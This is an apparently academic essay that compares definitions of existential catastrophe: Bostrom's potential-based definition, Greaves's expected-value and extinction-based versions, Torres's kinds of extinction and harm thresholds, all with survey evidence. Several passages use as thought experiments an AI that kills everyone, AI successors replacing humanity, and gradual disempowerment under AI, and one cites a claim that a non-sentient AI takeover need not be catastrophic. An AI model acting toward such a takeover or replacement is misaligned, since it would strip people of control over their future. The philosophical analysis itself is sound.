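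Cremer and Kemp also argue that a definition that seems neutral can hide values. Ord counts a permanent return to life before agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but they say he doesn't explain why farming, writing or states would bring us closer to our potential. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not find a long future without industry abhorrent. They note that Ord is enthusiastic about settling space and transforming human beings in the last chapter of *The Precipice*. Bostrom states his commitments explicitly, which at least lets readers see them and disagree.

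This is a fair criticism of how Ord applies his definition, but the definition itself allows other rankings. So does Greaves's version, which measures losses in expected value. Egalitarians could put their own values into her formula and conclude that a technologically advanced world divided into biological castes had lost nearly everything, while one that returned to small, equal communities had lost much less. They would still have to accept that we can compare all futures on one scale and that extinction would be an enormous loss. Those are substantial assumptions, but a person can hold them without being a transhumanist or a total utilitarian.

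### What surveys show

Cremer and Kemp have only indirect evidence that few people share the techno-utopian ranking. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral views that judge actions by their outcomes, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 responses came from men. That survey covers people who joined the association, and Cremer and Kemp say it is unknown how many others agree with it.

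Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how people judge Parfit's comparison. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the second and third meant judging extinction "uniquely bad". Some participants first read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. Others read that, if humanity survived, it would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

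The samples were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the percentage who judged extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Participants | No prompt | Long-term reminder | Utopian future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
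| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not tested | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | not tested | 95% |

The results without a prompt support Cremer and Kemp, because most people devoted to existential risk made a judgment that most of the public didn't share. But that version of the question left out whether the survivors would recover. Someone who assumed they would never rebuild could agree with Parfit's reasoning and still choose the first difference, since most of the future would already be lost when 80% died.

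Responses to the utopian version show that many people care about losing a very good future, at least once they have read a description of one. The description doesn't mention posthumans, space settlement or astronomical populations, so people can care about losing that future without being transhumanists. They needn't be total utilitarians either. In a separate study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly towards yes.

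More recent surveys support the same conclusion. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked two American samples (185 and 251 people) and a Chinese sample (143 people) whether extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. In each sample, between 66% and 70% said it would. Among the reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first two are about more than immediate suffering, but they seem closer to Adams's view than to total utilitarianism.

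People were less willing to give preventing extinction the priority Bostrom thinks it deserves. When Coleman and colleagues asked the larger American sample to rank eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median participant in the smaller sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority. In an experiment with 568 Americans, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value reasoning did not change how participants prioritised preventing extinction.

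Cremer and Kemp are probably right that most people would reject Bostrom's verdict on the billion-year society, but these surveys don't test that, because neither research team asked participants to compare extinction with permanent technological stagnation.

### Whether a minority view can define the field

Cremer and Kemp concede that how representative the approach is "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right". They object that it is dangerous to give one small group's view so much influence over decisions that affect everyone when people are uncertain about morality. They also argue that the issue matters outside academia, because the UN Secretary-General has used the field's ideas in a report on the UN's future, and a think tank has passed advice from the field's researchers to the British government.

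The objection is stronger against using the definition to set public priorities than against the definition itself. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of existential risk research, who said that climate change won't be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". Torres thinks the concept encourages people like Tallinn to dismiss enormous suffering. But a definition limited to extinction would exclude climate change without a runaway scenario at least as easily, since the potential-based definition covers both extinction and other losses of potential. The exclusion does harm only if people also believe that risks outside the category deserve little attention, and they can accept the definition without believing that.

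In his own democratic argument, Bostrom says that if policy should follow from informed deliberation, it should include reducing existential risk, because a majority of the world's population would plausibly support this after reflection. Schubert and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad, which is a little evidence for his claim. The training experiment by Coleman and colleagues is some evidence against it. Both results are about extinction, though, and people might agree after deliberation that extinction must be prevented but still disagree about stagnation.

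Cremer and Kemp recommend that researchers separate risks that look threatening on many moral views from those that look threatening only on a particular idea of our potential. An asteroid that could kill everyone belongs in the first group, and a permanent halt to technological progress at a good standard of living belongs in the second. Bostrom could do this and keep his general definition, but he could no longer count every case of permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe on descriptive grounds alone.

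## Defining the risk by extinction or by harm instead

Defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction is the simplest way to avoid arguing about which futures are catastrophes among those in which humanity survives. Greaves tries to build a definition like this before rejecting it as too narrow. Even this definition requires some of the same judgments about value.

### Building a definition from extinction

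In her first attempt at a definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. Like Bostrom, she adds that the extinction must be premature, since humanity can't last forever. Bostrom measures prematurity against technological maturity, which brings back an idea that critics reject. Using a date would be simpler, because someone who estimates the chance of extinction by 2100 doesn't need a view about how long humanity ought to last. However, a date doesn't determine which extinctions would be tragic.

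Her second correction concerns the word "species". Greaves thinks that, from an impartial point of view, humans are special because of their intelligence and their unusually high capacity for well-being. She therefore agrees with Bostrom that replacement by a different species need not be a catastrophe, as long as the successors have these qualities. It also doesn't matter where they live. If the Earth became uninhabitable while people thrived on other planets, humanity would have survived in the sense she cares about. But the survival of unrelated aliens wouldn't make up for the end of life from Earth. Her corrected definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

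Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" doesn't include the word "sentient", but he can class replacement by unconscious machines as flawed realization. A definition limited to extinction has no such class, so it has to specify in advance what a successor must be like. Greaves adds in a footnote that even a takeover by non-sentient AI need not be a catastrophe, if the AI then created large numbers of other beings with good lives. Under a definition limited to extinction, deciding who counts as human therefore involves deciding which futures are worth having.

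### Whether successors count

In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), Torres distinguishes terminal, final and normative extinction. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction happens if it dies out and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if we leave successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Suppose people use genetic engineering to create a posthuman species, and *Homo sapiens* gradually dies out. This is terminal extinction but not final extinction. Suppose instead that an AI kills everyone and spends the rest of time making paperclips. Torres says that this isn't final extinction either, because the AI is our successor, but most people would call it normative extinction. Greaves's definition covers final extinction and some cases of normative extinction, but not the end of *Homo sapiens*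 by itself.

Torres's *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) points out that two people can agree that we should avoid human extinction even if one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to replace it. If a superintelligent AI counted as our descendant and had a moral status comparable to ours, it could kill everyone alive without causing "human extinction" in the broad sense. Torres says this would be more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone.

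That is correct as a point about wording. In the 2023 essay, Torres goes further and says that, for the transhumanists and longtermists criticised there, the end of our species would be "a cause for rejoicing" if it left the right successors. A few people do hold something like this view, including the philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes. Shiller argued in 2017 that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives could use the planet's resources. But the broad definition doesn't commit anyone to Shiller's conclusion. Greaves says only that replacement *need not* be a catastrophe, and someone can use her definition and still think that killing eight billion people would be a monstrous crime.

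Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, takes the opposite approach and defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On her account, humanity ends if machines replace us, even if they can do everything we can. She suggests that it may matter to *us* that humans do these things, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe. Humanity also ends in three cases where *Homo sapiens* survives: a catastrophe leaves a few people who can never rebuild, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, or everyone lives a wretched life.

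This definition probably matches what many people care about, but it is no longer narrow. To apply it, we have to decide how bad people's lives must be before flourishing has ended, a decision that defining the risk by extinction was meant to avoid.

### How Torres's view changed

Torres didn't always object to counting successors. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), Torres gave a counterexample to each of the two definitions then in use. The first definition was the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. Over millions of years, we might evolve into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, but Torres thought this outcome looked "positively desirable".

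The second counterexample targets Bostrom's definition. Someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a computer, and the mind copies itself into a population that becomes superintelligent. These beings destroy humanity, settle space and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has neither died out nor lost its potential, so by Bostrom's wording no existential catastrophe has occurred. Torres proposed to solve both problems by defining the catastrophe in terms of what happens to our current population "or any future population that we care about". This gives the right answer in both cases, but a transhumanist and someone who wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* care about different future populations, so they would still disagree about which events are existential catastrophes.

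Two weeks later, in *A New Typology of Risks* (2015), Torres withdrew an earlier suggestion that "existential risk" should cover only extinction. A permanent totalitarian regime might rule out future lives worth living just as effectively as extinction, and humanity could never recover from either, so it could learn nothing useful from them. Torres later took the tentative view that the best definition depends on the audience. On this view, researchers speaking to the public should talk about extinction or the collapse of civilization, while a significant loss of expected value might be the best definition for establishing the field academically.

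The more recent criticism is mainly about the values behind the definition. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's short history of the field, describes the field's first wave as built on a transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview. The 2023 essay warns anyone who values *Homo sapiens* to be wary when people with this worldview talk about extinction. But none of this answers Torres's own counterexample from 2015: if evolving into a wiser species would be desirable, then the end of *Homo sapiens* isn't a catastrophe in itself.

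### Whether extinction is neutral ground

Cremer and Kemp think people are more likely to agree that extinction is bad than to agree about humanity's potential. Torres shows how limited this agreement is by distinguishing the process of going extinct from the resulting condition of being extinct. Nearly everyone thinks that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death, but people disagree about whether being extinct would also be bad.

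If a catastrophe killed everyone over the course of a week, the situation would get worse with each death. On what Torres calls equivalence views, it would stop getting worse after the last death, because nobody would be left to harm. On further-loss views, it would get sharply worse when the last person died. On pro-extinctionist views, it would improve at that point, although most people who hold these views would condemn killing anyone to bring about extinction.

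Total utilitarians hold a further-loss view, and for them the further loss is enormous. Torres cites an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next ten million years. This is about 60,000 times the number alive today, so if each of those lives counts as a loss, the deaths of everyone now living are a tiny part of the total. Other further-loss views emphasise the end of art and science, or of projects that take many generations. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference seems to be that other people will survive them, so it is natural to look for something beyond the deaths to explain why extinction is worse.

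In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) rejects this kind of reasoning using contractualism, roughly the theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. On her view, extinction would not be wrong if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

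Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. Torres thinks a violent extinction would be horrific, and worse than the death toll alone would make it, because people who knew that everything was ending would feel a despair that ordinary disasters don't cause. But on an equivalence view, there would be nothing bad about *Homo sapiens* coming to a voluntary and painless end, whether or not the species left successors. The complaint that transhumanists don't care about the survival of the species therefore needs some other support. Torres has some sympathy for a further-loss view called humanism, which might provide that support.

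People who disagree about all of this can still agree on whether extinction has happened, once they have decided whether successors count. This makes extinction much easier to study scientifically than the loss of potential. But extinction isn't a neutral basis for setting priorities, because giving it a special category makes most sense if something extra is lost when the last person dies. On an equivalence view, the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is just the deaths of the remaining 1%. Someone who holds that view has more reason to define the field by the amount of harm.

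### Definitions based on harm

Researchers already use the term "global catastrophe" for an event that does very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. The term has no standard threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, mentions a proposal to count any disaster that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, while the Global Challenges Foundation, a nonprofit, uses 10% of the world's population. That is now about 800 million people, 80 times the other death toll. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, so it meets the lower threshold but not the higher one.

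A definition that sets a threshold in deaths also needs a time limit and a baseline. Otherwise it would include ageing, which kills everyone eventually and which Torres's 2015 typology counted as a global catastrophic risk. To exclude ageing, the definition can count only deaths above the normal rate within, say, ten years.

Whether existential risk is defined by extinction or by harm affects which risks look important. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine (other researchers predict much less severe effects on the climate). He thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, so it would be a fairly minor extinction risk apart from its effects on our ability to deal with other threats. It would still be one of the worst risks on any measure of harm.

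The main argument for a harm-based definition is that potential-based definitions give too little weight to disasters from which humanity could recover. *Democratising Risk* quotes Bostrom's description of past catastrophes as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Under a potential-based definition, even billions of deaths matter little if humanity recovers, because the future might contain 10^16 lives or more.

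Ord has a partial answer. Cremer and Kemp report that he thinks it worth spending some resources on large catastrophes because they could make an existential catastrophe more likely later. He calls anything that does this a risk factor. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 units, and a war that kills three billion people raises the later chance of extinction by two percentage points. The war then reduces the expected value of the future by 2 units, in addition to the harm it does to its victims. The answer is only partial because this reduction depends entirely on what happens after the war. If we knew that the war would leave humanity's long-term prospects unchanged, the reduction would be zero even though the war would still kill three billion people.

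Cremer and Kemp also object that nobody understands society well enough to separate existential risks neatly from risk factors. Economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead, and historians have yet to answer the major question of whether a single catastrophe can change humanity's long-term course. I think this objection weakens Ord's position less than they suggest.

If we can't tell which disasters humanity would recover from, we have reason to give every large disaster some weight, and Toby Ord's idea of risk factors already does this.

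### Cremer and Kemp's four inquiries

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into four inquiries rather than offering a rival definition of existential risk. Extinction ethics would evaluate how good or bad human extinction would be. Existential ethics would compare different kinds of society and different futures, and so provide grounds for deciding what counts as an existential risk. Research on catastrophic risks would study the causes and probability of global catastrophes, and research on extinction risks would do the same for extinction. They consider the two kinds of ethics mainly philosophical and the two kinds of risk research better suited to scientific analysis.

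As evidence that people confuse these subjects, they note that the media have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years as a chance of extinction. Ord's figure also includes unrecoverable collapse and dystopia. Torres (2025), a specialist, seems to make the same mistake in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, which says that estimates of the probability of extinction this century range from roughly 16% to 30% and cites *The Precipice*. The lower figure appears to be Ord's 1 in 6.

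The division would make such mistakes less likely, and it would let people who disagree about ethics work on the same probabilities. But neither kind of risk research would clearly cover a permanent dictatorship, which might come to power without killing many people. Researchers in existential ethics could assess how bad the dictatorship would be, but somebody would still have to estimate how likely it is.

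### Six cases compared

The table applies four definitions to six cases. The outcome in each case is assumed to be foreseeable from the start. "Mass death" means a disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A dagger marks a verdict that depends on a value judgment.

| Case | Bostrom's definition | Loss of expected value | Extinction of *Homo sapiens* | Mass death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
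| A disaster kills everyone and leaves no successors | Yes | Yes† | Yes | Yes |
| A disaster kills 99% of people, and the survivors rebuild | No | No† | No | Yes |
| A brutal dictatorship rules the world permanently | Yes† | Yes† | No | No, unless it kills 10% |
| People live well for a billion years but can never reach technological maturity | Yes | Depends† | No | No |
| Flourishing successors peacefully replace us | No† | No† | Yes | No |
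| Humans live on, permanently without power, under AI | Depends† | Depends† | No | No |

Bostrom's verdict on the billion-year society is probably his least plausible, because it ignores how good people's lives are. The expected-value definition avoids this problem because its verdict depends on how good the society is. The dictatorship is marked with a dagger because it might reach technological maturity, and we would then have to judge whether its future was flawed.

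The expected-value definition does worse if successors replace us by force. Suppose humanity's future has an expected value of 10, and machines kill everyone and build a civilization worth 100. Even if the killing counts as a loss of 5, expected value rises from 10 to 95, which is enough for the massacre to qualify as an existential eucatastrophe. One could reply that no amount of happiness among the machines can compensate for murdering everyone, but a total utilitarian can't say that.

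The species definition puts this massacre in the same category as a peaceful succession over many generations, because *Homo sapiens* disappears in both. Finneron-Burns would accept this if the successors were machines, but it is much harder to accept if they are our distant descendants, who differ from us only as much as we differ from our evolutionary ancestors.

Counting deaths works least well for the dictatorship, which could torture billions of people over thousands of years without ever killing 10% of them. A broader measure of harm could include suffering and lost freedom, but people would then have to agree on how much each matters.

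The last case could happen without anyone dying or even suffering. It could come about through what AI researchers call "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over more and more work and decisions to AI systems until human wishes have little influence on the economy, government or culture, and people can no longer regain control. Neither the species definition nor the count of deaths covers this. Under Bostrom's definition, the AI systems might themselves be Earth-originating intelligent life with a great future, so whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on whether that future is desirable. Someone who thinks self-government is essential to a good human life could call the loss of control a catastrophe even if everyone lived in comfort.

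The gradual version is also a problem for definitions that require a single event. Suppose each of 45 steps reduces the expected value of the future by 5%. Together they remove about 90% of it, since 0.95^45 is about 0.1, but no single step comes near a 50% threshold. To count this as an existential catastrophe, Greaves would have to treat the whole process as one event.
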